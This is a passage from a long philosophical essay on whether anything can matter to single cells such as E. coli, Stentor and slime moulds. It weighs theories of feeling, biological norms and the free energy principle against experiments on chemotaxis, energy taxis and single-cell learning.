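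Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka address feeling more directly in their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*. They looked for a capacity that would show that evolution had produced conscious animals, and chose what they call unlimited associative learning. Suppose a fish learns that food follows a red striped disc, but not a plain red disc or a green striped one. It learns this even though the food arrives some seconds after the disc has gone. If a flash of light then regularly comes before the disc, the fish starts to respond to the flash. If the food later makes it ill, the fish loses interest in the disc as well. An animal with unlimited associative learning can learn in these ways about an enormous range of new stimuli and actions.

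Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that such an animal must combine many features into one percept, hold on to it over time, compare different things by their value, and distinguish its own movements from changes in the world. They think a system with all these abilities working together has at least minimal consciousness. They find this kind of learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods (such as honeybees), and octopuses and their relatives. They suggest that it first evolved about half a billion years ago.

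*E. coli* falls far short of this. Its methyl tags adjust to the level of MeAsp but keep no record of whether MeAsp ever fed the cell, so the cell cannot use them to learn that the substance is worthless. But Ginsburg and Jablonka offer only a sign of consciousness, and lacking it does not prove that a system isn't conscious. A newborn baby, for example, may feel pain before it can learn in all these ways. Because their list describes what a system does, their reasoning would also apply to something without neurons if it could learn like the fish. The proposal therefore gives us a reason to expect feeling in animals with complex nervous systems, but only a weak reason to deny it elsewhere.

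### Whether all life feels

If cells do feel, then sugar could matter to *E. coli* even on Korsgaard's terms. Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, comes close to this view without adopting it. Following the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, he says that a soap bubble has an inside but no genuine interior because, unlike a cell, it does not produce its own boundary from within. He had argued earlier that this interior is a precursor to the inner life of a conscious being. But he holds that a single cell makes sense of its surroundings without being cognitive, if cognition means being directed at objects that have more to them than is present at the moment. He also declines to attribute mind to all matter. A membrane can enclose molecules without any feeling inside, so the step from an interior to an inner life needs further argument.

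Thompson returned to the question in his 2022 paper *Could All Life Be Sentient?* He thought one could make a plausible case that all life is sentient, but that showing an organism is driven by value still falls short of showing that it feels anything.

If a point of view without feeling is only a figure of speech, then someone who thinks sugar has value from the cell's own point of view can conclude that the cell must feel, but someone who is confident that bacteria feel nothing can conclude that sugar has no such value. The cell would swim in the same way in either case, so its swimming isn't evidence for either conclusion.

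Arthur Reber, František Baluška and William Miller are less cautious, claiming in *The Sentient Cell* (2023) that all cells are sentient and that feeling began with the first cells. They think this avoids having to explain how feeling could arise in an animal whose ancestors felt nothing, but they would still have to explain how it could arise at the origin of life from chemicals that felt nothing. In 2024, David Robinson and colleagues, including Victor Sourjik, who studies bacterial chemotaxis, replied in *EMBO Reports* that the theory lacks empirical evidence.

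The debate about plants faces a similar problem. In 2018, Ken Yokawa, Baluška and colleagues reported that ether stopped Venus flytraps from closing when touched, and that the plants recovered once the ether had gone. Ether suppresses the electrical signals that close the trap, so it would have this effect whether or not the plants felt anything. The result therefore does not show that the ether made them unconscious. Masi points out that even in people, a lack of response under an anaesthetic does not prove a lack of experience. A flytrap's failure to close under ether can therefore hardly show that it felt anything before.

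In a 2025 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness may depend on being alive, which he distinguished from the claim that everything alive is conscious. If he is right, self-maintenance could be necessary for feeling but not sufficient. This would explain why metabolism seems relevant to mattering, as Jonas thought, without implying that anything matters to a bacterium or a plant.

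### Mattering without feeling

Many defenders of the organisational account say that things can matter to a cell that feels nothing. They can point out that people suffer harms they do not feel. In Feinberg's example, a lie makes someone an object of contempt in a remote part of the country. The victim never hears of it, but Feinberg thinks that it injures him because he has an interest in his good name. Likewise, a patient who bleeds heavily under anaesthetic is in danger even though she feels nothing. But both victims can feel at other times, and what happens to them matters because of what they want or because of the lives they would otherwise go on to have. The examples show that a creature need not feel every harm, but they leave open whether it must be able to feel something.

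Korsgaard's description of pleasure as a perception of the good suggests a better argument. If feelings are perceptions, there must be something for them to perceive, so injury must already have been bad for organisms before any of them felt pain. She can answer that it was bad only in the functional sense, as rust is bad for a knife. But unlike a knife, organisms were avoiding and repairing damage long before there were brains, so it is not obvious that damage began to matter to them only when it began to hurt.

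The idea that things can matter more to some creatures than to others is not in dispute. Korsgaard thinks a creature has more of a self when its past shapes how it experiences the present, as when repeated beatings make an animal fearful. She says something can matter to you only to the extent that there is a unified "you". Death may therefore matter less to an animal whose experiences are disconnected, though she says in a note that she is ambivalent about this conclusion.

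Those who think things can matter without being felt can extend the scale downwards. Di Paolo's adaptive cell responds to whether its situation is getting better or worse. A cell that also responded to its own metabolism would take more of its situation into account, and it could do this without feeling anything. On this view, sugar matters slightly to *E. coli*, over the few seconds that its methyl tags cover, while many more things matter to a dog, and for much longer.

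But one could also rank thermostats on this scale, by how much information they use. Some other difference must explain why the cell belongs on the scale and thermostats don't. If the cell feels, Korsgaard could say that this difference is feeling. If it doesn't, the best remaining candidate is that the cell will die if it goes too long without food.

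## Whether a condition of survival is a norm for the system

Defenders of the organisational account have a three-line argument that food matters to a cell:

1. The system exists only if it does X.
2. So the system ought to do X.
3. So X matters to the system.

For *E. coli*, X has to be something general, such as "take in enough food to replace what decays". It cannot be "swim towards galactose", because the cell can live on other foods and, in a well-stirred flask, without swimming. The dispute is about the two steps that begin with "so". Nobody disputes the first line, which biologists can check by starving cells.

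### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin to say how they ought to be. The same complaint applies to treating a condition of survival as a norm. A snowman exists only if it stays below freezing, but nobody concludes that it ought to stay cold. A cell feeds itself, while a snowman does nothing to stay cold. But this is only one more fact about the cell, and Hume would ask how an "ought" follows from it.

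Defenders of the conclusion that a cell "ought" to eat need only a standard by which its feeding can succeed or fail. They don't claim that the cell has a duty to eat; a chess move, similarly, can be bad without being immoral. They still have to explain why the standard is survival.

They reply that a system must survive for there to be anything to assess, a point on which Barandiaran and Egbert also relied. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) therefore treat the conditions on which a self-maintaining system depends as norms for its activity. The cell's existence does not depend on how brightly it glows under a microscope, though an observer could judge it by that standard.

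In 2006, David Enoch raised a difficulty for similar arguments about people, which derive norms from what it takes to be an agent. Someone could agree that she would not count as an agent unless she met the norms, and still ask why she should be an agent rather than something slightly different. We can likewise ask why there should be a cell rather than a puddle of chemicals, and the question still needs an answer even though no cell can ask it. The reply about conditions of existence therefore gives defenders a standard of success but not an "ought" with any authority, since only a standard of success needs no justification to the thing it applies to.

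The standard may also be impossible to violate. If a system must meet the norm to exist, every existing system meets it, as the title of Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo's *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013) suggests. Barandiaran and Egbert answer this objection with their precarious region, where a cell still exists but will die unless something changes. Heras-Escribano and his co-authors argue that dispositions can explain some living processes better than norms can. On this approach, a cell is disposed to swim up a gradient as salt is disposed to dissolve, and calling the swimming correct adds nothing. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that following a rule differs from merely thinking that one is following it, a difference a cell cannot mistake because it does not think.

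The two sides disagree about whether a standard can belong to a system that never applies it. No experiment could settle this, since both expect the same movements from the cell. Defenders can reasonably say that a standard can belong to such a system, if they mean only that the system's own activity fixes the standard.

### Flames, hurricanes and droplets

If anything that must act to persist has norms, a great many things have them. The philosopher Justin Garson raises this as a "liberality objection" to closure of constraints, because he thinks such closure is found in many simple systems that nobody regards as alive.

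A candle flame is the usual example. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns to vapour, while the hot gas rises and draws in fresh oxygen. If the flame stopped doing these things, it would go out. Mossio and colleagues exclude it by requiring differentiation, meaning that the system must produce distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways. The requirement has a purpose, since it makes little sense to ask what each part is for in a system without different parts. It gives a reason to deny that the flame has parts with functions, but no reason to deny that a draught is bad for the flame as a whole.

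Critics also argue that the number of constraints in a system depends on how an investigator divides it up, and that even a candle flame has closure when analysed more closely. For instance, the pool of melted wax and the rising column of gas could count as two structures that the flame makes and needs. Defenders can reject the pool, because the flame uses it up and a constraint has to survive the process it channels. It is less clear whether they can reject the column of gas. Another defence treats closure as a source of models that guide experiments rather than as a definition that must classify every system. This may be good scientific practice, but defenders wanted a norm that holds whatever anyone is investigating.

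Differentiation does not exclude hurricanes so easily, since the eye, the wall of cloud around it and the outflow at the top all behave differently. But a hurricane lacks adaptivity. When it drifts over cold water it weakens, and nothing in it responds by steering it back to warmer water. Di Paolo introduced adaptivity to explain how an organism could be doing badly while still alive, so defenders are not inventing the condition just to exclude hurricanes. The exclusion can also be tested. If meteorologists found that hurricanes regularly changed course when they began to lose energy, and recovered as a result, defenders would have to accept that hurricanes have norms too.

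Self-propelled oil droplets are more like bacteria. In 2007, Martin Hanczyc and colleagues described droplets that carried a chemical fuel and moved through alkaline water. A reaction at the surface produced soap-like molecules, and uneven surface tension then propelled the droplet. Its movement brought it into fresh alkaline water, which kept the reaction going. The droplet could also follow a gradient towards water that was more alkaline.

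A defender can point out that the droplet is still there after its fuel has run out, so its existence never depended on moving. But if we take the system to be the reaction and not the drop of oil, the system does end when the movement ends. The defender must then say that the reaction does not rebuild the oil that holds it together, whereas a cell's metabolism rebuilds the cell. Measuring how long the droplets keep moving would also help. If more alkaline water makes them use up their fuel faster, then climbing the gradient shortens the time they can move.

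*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), which Barrett co-wrote, discusses an experiment in which researchers put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and apply about 26,000 volts. After about 40 seconds the beads link up into a branching tree. The tree repairs itself when damaged, moves towards sources of energy and changes shape to get round obstacles. The experimenters suggest that it obeys the rule "behave so as to persist". But its formation coincides with a sharp rise in the system's entropy production, roughly the rate at which it turns usable energy into waste heat. Perhaps the tree tends towards higher entropy production and persists only because persisting increases it. Researchers could test this by finding conditions in which the tree would produce more entropy by breaking up, and seeing whether it does.

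*The Challenge of Normativity* asks what directs the process towards preserving the tree. The tree and the charges on the surface of the oil affect each other, whereas the voltage affects the tree but does not depend on it. The more the tree's preservation is due to factors like the voltage, the less reason there is to credit the tree with a norm. The paper does not decide whether the tree has one.

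So far, defenders have needed three requirements to deal with awkward cases: differentiation for the flame, adaptivity for the hurricane and self-production for the droplet. The list is less arbitrary than it may seem to a critic who suspects that they compiled it by looking at cells. A system that regulates itself needs some part that does the regulating, so adaptivity already requires differentiation. Bich, who also writes on biological organisation, likewise moves from basic self-maintenance to regulatory control. That leaves two requirements, self-production and regulation, and there are reasons for each apart from the awkward cases.

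Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist, tries to use a single requirement, without adding regulation. He imagines a set of molecules that speed up one another's production and release a by-product that assembles into a shell around them. The shell and the reactions depend on each other as a cell's membrane and metabolism do. Each process stops the other from running to its natural end, and if the shell breaks, the contents can build a new one. Nothing in a flame restrains the burning that will end it, so the flame fails Deacon's test. His imaginary capsule passes, although it does little except rebuild itself. Anyone who finds it incredible that things could matter to such a capsule will want to require regulation as well.

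### Systems that keep to their usual states

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston applied first to the brain and later to living systems in general, would spread goals more widely still. A bead on a weak spring in water shows the basic idea. Water molecules knock the bead about and the spring pulls it back, so that after a while there is a fixed probability, p(x), of finding it at each distance x from its resting place. The quantity −ln p(x) is called surprise, and it is high where the bead is rarely found. If the spring pulls the bead back at an average velocity of −kx, and D measures the strength of the random knocks, then:

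−kx = D × (slope of ln p(x))

On average, then, the bead drifts towards less surprising positions. We can describe it as if it expected to be near its resting place and acted to make this true, but this description uses only information about where the bead usually is.

Friston argued in 2013 that any random system that settles into a steady pattern and has a "Markov blanket" "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity". A Markov blanket is a set of variables between the system's inside and outside. Anyone who knows their values learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, and the system behaves as if it were keeping free energy low. If behaving this way were enough for a norm, persisting would be enough, and the second line of the argument would hold for two pendulum clocks that have fallen into step.

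In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) reply that Friston and his followers confuse persistence with self-production. A crystal that forms in a supersaturated solution organises itself and lasts, but it does not continually regenerate the processes that made it. Likewise, nothing in Friston's systems has to be regenerated once the steady pattern has set in. The theorist assumes a Markov blanket, whereas a cell has to make its membrane. Di Paolo and his co-authors add that much of what affects a cell does not pass through such a blanket. For example, radiation strikes its interior directly, and bacteria take in rings of DNA from one another.

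They regard the blanket as a problem that Friston's followers might solve. But they think the steady pattern is incompatible with their own view, because an adaptive system changes the conditions that govern its behaviour and so cannot keep the same probabilities throughout. This seems too strong for *E. coli*. A modeller can treat methylation as a change in the rules by which the receptors respond, or as one more variable in a larger system whose rules stay the same. Their argument works better for development and learning, where new kinds of behaviour appear. They do not claim to have proved the two theories irreconcilable, and they accept that Friston's methods may be useful in particular studies.

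A simpler objection is that the system can die. If random disturbances of every size can strike Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell, one will eventually push it below the level from which it can recover. In the long run, then, we should expect to find the cell dead. A theorist can avoid this result by considering only the time when the cell is alive, but she has then chosen survival as the standard before starting the calculation. Whether a system's usual state is its goal is a conceptual question, separate from the technical question of how many systems the mathematics covers, and the example of the bead suggests that the answer is no.

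### Cells that burst and salmon that spawn

Even if survival can set a norm for a system, that norm may be the wrong one. Some strains of *E. coli* carry a ring of DNA with genes for a toxin called a colicin, for immunity to the toxin, and often for a protein that breaks the cell open. When DNA damage switches on these genes in a few cells, those cells fill with toxin, burst and die. The toxin kills competing bacteria but spares relatives that carry the same ring. The cell that bursts has failed completely by the standard of its own survival, although every part of it did what selection favoured.

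One reply is to accept this conclusion. Bursting is bad for the cell and good for its relatives, and a theory of what is good for an organism need not count everything the organism does as good for it. This seems right about what matters to an organism, but anyone who accepts it must give up explaining all biological functions by the survival of the individual.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, take the other course and treat successive generations as one self-maintaining system. On this view, a Pacific salmon that spawns and dies has kept its organisation going in its young. But a parent does not usually depend on its offspring to exist, so the two do not support each other as a membrane and a metabolism do. Saborido and colleagues can say that a form of organisation persists, rather than an individual. The norm then seems to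 belong to the lineage, and it is hard to see how a lineage could have a standpoint.

Ordinary cell division makes the choice awkward. When *E. coli* divides, two cells replace one. If the norm is that this individual should continue, dividing looks as bad as dying. If the norm is that its organisation should continue in some cell, dividing is a success, but so is bursting to save a dozen relatives. Defenders might answer that a dividing cell's own processes carry on without a break, while those of a bursting cell stop. That distinguishes the two cases, but it makes the norm about unbroken activity rather than the survival of one individual. Biologists can find out who benefits when a cell bursts, but they cannot use the same methods to determine whether the norm belongs to the cell, the colony or the ring of DNA.

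Harmful habits raise the problem within a single life. A smoker can succeed or fail in finding a cigarette, but failing would be better for her survival. In *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, Mojica (2021) describes how theorists in Varela's tradition extend self-maintenance from biological norms to cognitive and social ones. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) treat goals as constraints on how an agent's sensing and moving unfold, and ground them in self-maintenance instead of past selection. A smoking habit fits this account because each cigarette strengthens the urge for the next. The smoker therefore has two conflicting norms, one from her body and one from her habit.

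That is a believable description of smoking, but it raises the question about flames again. A candle flame also keeps itself going, so a habit must do more than that to set a norm. And if the cigarette matters to anyone, it matters to the smoker and not to the habit, so defenders must explain how the habit's norm becomes the smoker's.

### Whether survival can make a good state better

Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, raises a different worry about the same tradition. If the basic value is a system's persistence, then only states that threaten it are bad, and all the states in which the system can survive have equal value. Barrett calls such a norm proscriptive because it only forbids. A prescriptive norm would also make some viable states better than others.

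He does not think that adaptivity fills the gap. In his reading, Di Paolo's adaptive system acts only to restore itself, and any improvement is luck. He doubts that such a norm could account for creativity or enjoyment. But theorists in this tradition cannot simply add a positive norm. They hold that a system's norms come from its self-maintenance, so they would have to show how self-maintenance produces a positive one.

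Barandiaran and Egbert's normative field supports Barrett's reading because it is zero wherever the cell is safe. In later work on malfunction, Barandiaran uses the field to distinguish traits that act in the right direction but too slowly, traits that act in the wrong direction, and traits that have no effect. The field therefore allows for degrees of failure but not of success.

If we take accidents into account, some viable states are better for survival than others. In the same model, with food held at 1.4, a cell dies if its A falls below about 1.76. A cell with A at 3 would die after suddenly losing a little over 41% of its A, while a cell at 7.57 could lose about 76% and recover. Both are viable, but the second will probably last longer if accidents of all sizes happen at random. *The Challenge of Normativity* mentions a similar recent proposal, in which a model maximises variables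 related to viability. Barrett's claim that viable states are all equal therefore holds only if nothing unexpected ever happens to the system.

When food is short, the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn into a spore, which barely metabolises and can survive for years. If lasting as long as possible were the only standard for ranking states, the bacterium would do best to become a spore and remain one, even with food all around it. Defenders of this standard could say that a spore hardly maintains itself and so hardly counts as succeeding. But they would then be valuing activity as well as survival, which is a positive norm of the sort Barrett asked for, and would need to explain where that norm comes from. A mathematical ranking of a cell's possible states by survival cannot show that survival is the only thing that can go well for the cell.

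### From a norm to concern

Someone could accept all these norms and still deny that anything matters to the cell, because a thing can be good for a system without mattering to it. Weber and Varela rely on Jonas to fill this gap. Di Paolo admits that Jonas's argument depends partly on our own experience of concern, since a chemist who only watched a metabolism from outside would never find concern there.

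Our experience is poor evidence about bacteria. A person has a metabolism, a nervous system and feelings all at once, so we cannot tell from our own case which of them concern depends on. Under anaesthesia, a patient's metabolism continues, but as far as she can tell afterwards, her concern stops. This suggests that metabolism alone does not produce the concern we know from experience, although there might be some other kind.

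*The Challenge of Normativity* uses experience more carefully. It starts with a person who feels vaguely uncomfortable and shifts about without knowing what would help. She has no definite goal, but she is sensitive to small differences between better and worse, and they incline her to act. The paper proposes an account of norms that requires this sensitivity but not the feeling. On this account, behaviour follows a norm only if such differences guide it now, and a history of selection is not enough. The paper concedes that it has not ruled out that the differences must be felt.

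On this view, a system can have a norm without responding to it. A lethal dose of radiation is bad for us, but we cannot sense it, so nothing we do reflects the danger unless an instrument detects it. *E. coli* is in a similar position with food, because the chemicals it responds to usually, but not always, indicate what it needs. *The Challenge of Normativity* allows that a system can follow a norm through such a stand-in, if the processes by which the system produces itself also direct how it uses the stand-in.

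Biologists can test whether hunger changes how a cell searches for food by comparing starved and well-fed cells. If it does, then how well off the cell is affects what it does. Di Paolo would call that a standpoint and Korsgaard would call it good functioning, and measuring how the cell swims could not settle which of them is right.

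## What experiments on single cells show

Experiments have shown that hunger can change how bacteria respond to sugar. The earlier assumption that it doesn't, which goes back to experiments Julius Adler published in 1969, is only partly true of *E. coli* and largely false of some other bacteria.

### Swimming towards useless chemicals

In the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria find food by sensing the energy they get from it. Adler tested this idea, and *Cellular Motility* (Lecuit, 2021) reproduces his method from the original paper. Adler filled a thin glass tube with a solution of one chemical, pushed it into a drop of water containing *E. coli* and left it there for an hour. He then washed the outside of the tube, grew the bacteria from inside it on a plate and counted the colonies the next day. He estimated the error at about 15%. Tubes with no attractant collected about 3,000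 bacteria, and he subtracted this number from his other counts.

The cells swam towards only some of the substances they could live on, which suggests that they were not sensing energy. Glucose attracted about 187,000 bacteria at the best concentration. Glycerol attracted none, although *E. coli* can grow on it alone. The cells also swam strongly towards the amino acid serine but ignored pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use for energy. When Adler combined pyruvate with an attractant, the cells responded to the attractant as usual, so pyruvate was not disabling them.

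Adler also tested two strains that could not use galactose. One had a mutation in each of three genes needed to break the sugar down, and the other lacked those genes. Both swam strongly towards galactose. He had purified the sugar, so traces of glucose were unlikely to explain the result.

Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical is "neither required, nor sufficient" for attracting bacteria to it. The mutants are good evidence that it is not required. But these experiments compared different chemicals and different strains, not hungry and well-fed cells of the same strain, so they do not show whether a cell's condition affects how strongly it responds.

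### Steering by energy

Part of Adler's evidence has since come into doubt. As Egbert and colleagues point out, Igor Zhulin and his collaborators found that *E. coli* does swim towards glycerol, at concentrations similar to those Adler used.

Biologists now call this kind of movement energy taxis. The cell responds to a chemical's effect on its energy production rather than to the chemical itself (Alexandre, 2010, *Coupling metabolism and chemotaxis-dependent behaviours by energy taxis receptors*).

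Aer, one of five receptors in *E. coli*, is the bacterium's best-understood energy sensor. It has no sensing part outside the cell. It holds a small molecule called FAD, which gains or loses electrons as the cell's respiration changes. *The Aer protein and the serine chemoreceptor Tsr independently sense intracellular energy* (Rebbapragada, Johnson and colleagues, 1997) identified Aer as a sensor of energy levels inside the cell rather than of the surroundings. *Redox properties and PAS domain structure of the Escherichia coli energy sensor* (2022) describes how changes in FAD alter Aer's shape and so regulate CheA, an enzyme the other receptors also control.

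Biologists have tested Aer alone by removing the other receptors from cells. These cells swam towards galactose, ribose and glucose, but not towards aspartate. The same cells with a mutant Aer that could not hold FAD swam towards none of these substances. An ordinary *E. coli* cell can therefore find galactose in at least two ways, by detecting the sugar itself with its receptor Trg and by detecting the sugar's effect on the cell's metabolism with Aer.

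Energy taxis can also keep a cell away from extremes. In *Behavioral responses of Escherichia coli to changes in redox potential*, researchers put cells in a gradient of two chemicals, benzoquinone and benzoquinol, that interfere with the flow of electrons in respiration. The cells gathered in a narrow band, and those that swam out either side tumbled and returned. *E. coli* also gathers where oxygen is low, whereas *Bacillus subtilis*, which detects oxygen directly, goes where oxygen is highest.

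The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* finds food mainly by energy taxis. The table compares its behaviour with what Adler found in *E. coli*.

| What the experimenter does | *E. coli* in Adler's experiments | *A. brasilense* |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a chemical that resembles a food but that the cell cannot use | The cell swims towards it | The cell ignores it |
| Stops the cell from using one attractant | The cell still swims towards it | The cell ignores that attractant but still responds to others |
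| Adds another usable food | The cell still responds to the attractant | The cell stops responding to attractants |

Other species use energy taxis too. According to *Campylobacter jejuni uses energy taxis and a dehydrogenase enzyme for l-fucose chemotaxis* (2023), this gut bacterium finds the sugar fucose using an enzyme that processes it. *Salmonella Uses Energy Taxis to Benefit from Intestinal Inflammation* (2013) reports that *Salmonella* swims towards nitrate, which it can use in place of oxygen. Fewer mutants without the receptor Tsr than normal cells entered a tube of dilute nitrate, but equal numbers entered a tube without nitrate. Restoring the gene for Tsr improved the mutants' response.

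Energy taxis differs somewhat from responding to hunger because, as Alexandre notes, cells return to their usual pattern of swimming after a change. A cell that stayed short of energy might therefore soon swim as it did before, while still in danger. There is better evidence that hunger itself affects *E. coli* over longer periods. In 2020, Bin Ni, Victor Sourjik and colleagues reported that cells growing slowly on poor food devote more resources to flagella and the rest of the machinery for chemotaxis, even when there is no gradient to follow.

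### Whether this makes the bacterium an agent

*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran and colleagues, gives as its positive example a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. *A. brasilense* fits the example well. *E. coli* fits it when Aer guides the cell, but not clearly when the cell climbs a gradient of MeAsp, an attractant it cannot use as food. On the paper's definition, then, the same cell may be an agent in one gradient and not in another, although it uses the same motors in both.

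Barandiaran and his colleagues could accept this, since a person's tremor is not an action even though her walking is. But they also need to show that Aer makes the cell's swimming depend on the condition of the whole cell. Aer responds to only one aspect of metabolism, and benzoquinone can affect that aspect without feeding the cell. If no bacterium's metabolism influenced its movement, they would have to give up their example but not their definition.

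People who attribute goals on the basis of behaviour can use the same experiments to decide what a cell's goal is. If *A. brasilense* were after a particular chemical, it would keep swimming towards that chemical even when it could no longer use it. It doesn't, so "more energy" describes its goal better. By the same test, the goal of Adler's galactose mutants is galactose, or whatever binds to the receptor. If cells did not reliably reach any particular state, that would count against saying that they have a goal.

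Other evidence also supports the selectionist explanation of why *E. coli* pursues some useless chemicals. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (2021) reports that the strongest attractants tend to be the foods that bacteria prefer. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* (2017) gives an example from *Pseudomonas putida*. Of 15 similar compounds, only one supported growth, and the receptor bound that one almost nine times as tightly as it bound the others on average. We would expect this if selection had favoured finding food and the receptor also responded to similar compounds. If the strength of attraction were unrelated to usefulness in the places where bacteria live, selectionists would have to find a different function for the receptors.

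Dretske holds that a system can be definitely mistaken only if it can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. *E. coli* meets the first requirement because it can detect galactose in two ways, but these experiments don't show it learning a new one. None of the results affects the view that mattering requires feeling, because a cell could monitor its energy without feeling anything.

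### A cell that tries something else

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell that attaches itself to pond weed and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny hairs. In the early 1900s, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted carmine, a red powder, at one species, *Stentor roeselii*. At first the cell bent away. If the powder kept coming, it reversed the beating of its hairs, then contracted into its tube, and finally let go and swam off.

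Jennings used such observations against the physiologist Jacques Loeb. As *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* recounts, Loeb explained much of the movement of simple organisms as reactions to forces, such as light or a chemical gradient, that act on them unevenly. But if the same powder produced a different reaction each time, the cell's response had to depend on some change inside it as well as on these outside forces.

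In 1967, researchers tried and failed to repeat Jennings's experiment, using a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which spends more of its time swimming. In 2019, Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena returned to Jennings's species, *S. roeselii*, and filmed several dozen cells while squirting them with tiny plastic beads. The cells varied widely, and few went through the whole sequence. Taken together, though, they usually reversed the beating of their hairs or bent before they contracted, and contracted before they let go.

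After a contraction, a cell's choice between contracting again and letting go was consistent with a fair coin toss. On that model, a cell contracts twice on average before it lets go, and one cell in eight contracts more than three times. The model also implies that a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to let go next than one that has contracted once. The order of the responses shows that *Stentor* keeps some trace of earlier events, but the fit to a coin toss suggests that it does not count its contractions.

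*Stentor* can also learn to ignore a repeated stimulus, which psychologists call habituation. If an experimenter keeps tapping its dish, the cell contracts at first and later stops responding. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes evidence that the cell learns this by switching between distinct states. A group of cells can therefore appear to learn gradually even though each cell changes suddenly, at a different time from the others. Lyon warns that averages over many cells can hide much of what each one does.

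In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) treats *Stentor* as a model case of simple learning and choice between actions. He argues that one could write the cell's whole behaviour as an algorithm and, in principle, build it in electronic circuits. If he is right, having several responses and an internal state that selects among them is not enough to show that the cell represents the beads or that they matter to it.

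### What a slime mould keeps

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can cover 900 square centimetres and creep at up to 5 centimetres an hour (Reid, 2023, *Thoughts from the forest floor*). Its own condition affects its behaviour. When experimenters put two genetically identical cells in a dish with food, a cell began foraging soonest if it was starved and its neighbour was well fed.

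In a famous experiment published in 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues filled a maze with a slime mould and placed food at two points. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until one tube joined the food by the shortest path. Reid explains that shorter routes carry more fluid, and that tubes carrying more fluid grow thicker while the others decay. The flow through the cell's body therefore determines which route remains, so the cell does not need an internal map of the maze.

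A slime mould can also keep a record outside its body. It leaves a trail of slime as it crawls and usually avoids that trail afterwards. In 2012, Reid and his colleagues tested whether the trail helps it escape from a U-shaped trap with sugar on the far side. On clean agar, 96% of the slime moulds reached the sugar. When the researchers covered the surface with slime beforehand, so that a cell could not distinguish its own trail, only 33% did.

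Tests of habituation in slime moulds needed more careful controls, because a cell that stops responding may be tired or have damaged sensors. In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge of agar to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which repel slime moulds, and control bridges were plain. The cells crossed the bitter bridges slowly at first, but within days they crossed almost as fast as the controls. Fatigue does not easily explain these results, because cells used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, and the cells avoided the familiar substance again after two days without it.

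Vogel and Dussutour also found that a slime mould used to salt could pass this on to one that had never encountered it, if the two stayed fused for long enough. Stored sodium may partly explain this. In 2019, Dussutour's group reported that slime moulds absorb sodium as they become used to salt and keep it through a month of dormancy. When the researchers made cells that were not used to salt absorb sodium for two hours, the cells behaved as if they were used to it. The stored salt carries information about the cell's past, but it may just make salt outside the cell less disturbing, in which case there is no need to say that it stands for anything.

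The best case for a slime mould representing something absent comes from an experiment on timing. In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa, Nakagaki and colleagues exposed slime moulds to three short spells of cooler, drier air at regular intervals, for example ten minutes in every hour. The cells slowed down each time. The researchers then kept conditions favourable, and many of the cells slowed down when the fourth spell would have come, with no change in the air to trigger it.

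Saigusa and colleagues explained this with a model of many internal oscillators with different rhythms. The repeated spells bring the oscillators with the matching rhythm into step, where they stay for a while afterwards. Someone who thinks that goals require representation could say that the rhythm stood for the next cold spell and was inaccurate when none came. But a child's swing also keeps its rhythm after the pushing stops, and it does not represent another push. Unlike the swing, the slime mould uses its rhythm to control a response that helps it in bad conditions. Whether this is enough for representation depends on the theory, as it did with the magnetic bacteria.

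### Whether a paramecium can learn what a signal means

In habituation, an organism responds less to a repeated stimulus, while in associative learning it comes to respond to one stimulus because that stimulus has occurred together with another. The American psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported associative learning in *Paramecium aurelia* in 1952. She lowered a platinum wire into a dish of cells about forty times, coating it every third time with bacteria, which the cells eat. When she later lowered a clean wire, many of the trained cells gathered on it. Fewer cells gathered if they had previously been exposed only to a clean wire or to no wire.

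Donald Jensen objected in 1957 that Gelber had left bacteria in the water, so the trained cells might have gathered near the wire because the remaining food was there. The next year, Marvin Katz and William Deterline repeated the experiment with additional controls and also concluded that it did not show learning. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Samuel Gershman and colleagues argue that critics dismissed Gelber too quickly and that her results deserve a fresh look. Their argument is a good reason to repeat her experiments, but reassessing old data cannot replace the missing controls.

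Other experiments avoid the problem of leftover food. In 1979, Todd Hennessey and colleagues paired a vibration with an electric shock and reported that paramecia came to avoid the vibration alone. In 2019, Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues used *Amoeba proteus*, which normally crawls towards the negative side of an electric field. They put an attractive chemical on the positive side. Afterwards, many of the amoebae crawled towards the positive side even without the chemical, and did so for 44 minutes on average. These studies suggest that single cells may be able to form associations, although a lasting after-effect of the training chemical can look like learning.

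If a cell does learn in this way, it seems to meet Dretske's requirement, as his puppy did. Fred Adams, who excludes bacteria from cognition, would then have to either accept that some single cells have it or require more than learned meaning. If all these reports were wrong, the organisational account would be largely unaffected, because it does not require learning. Levin and Resnik would probably credit the cell with less intelligence, but it could still be goal-directed.

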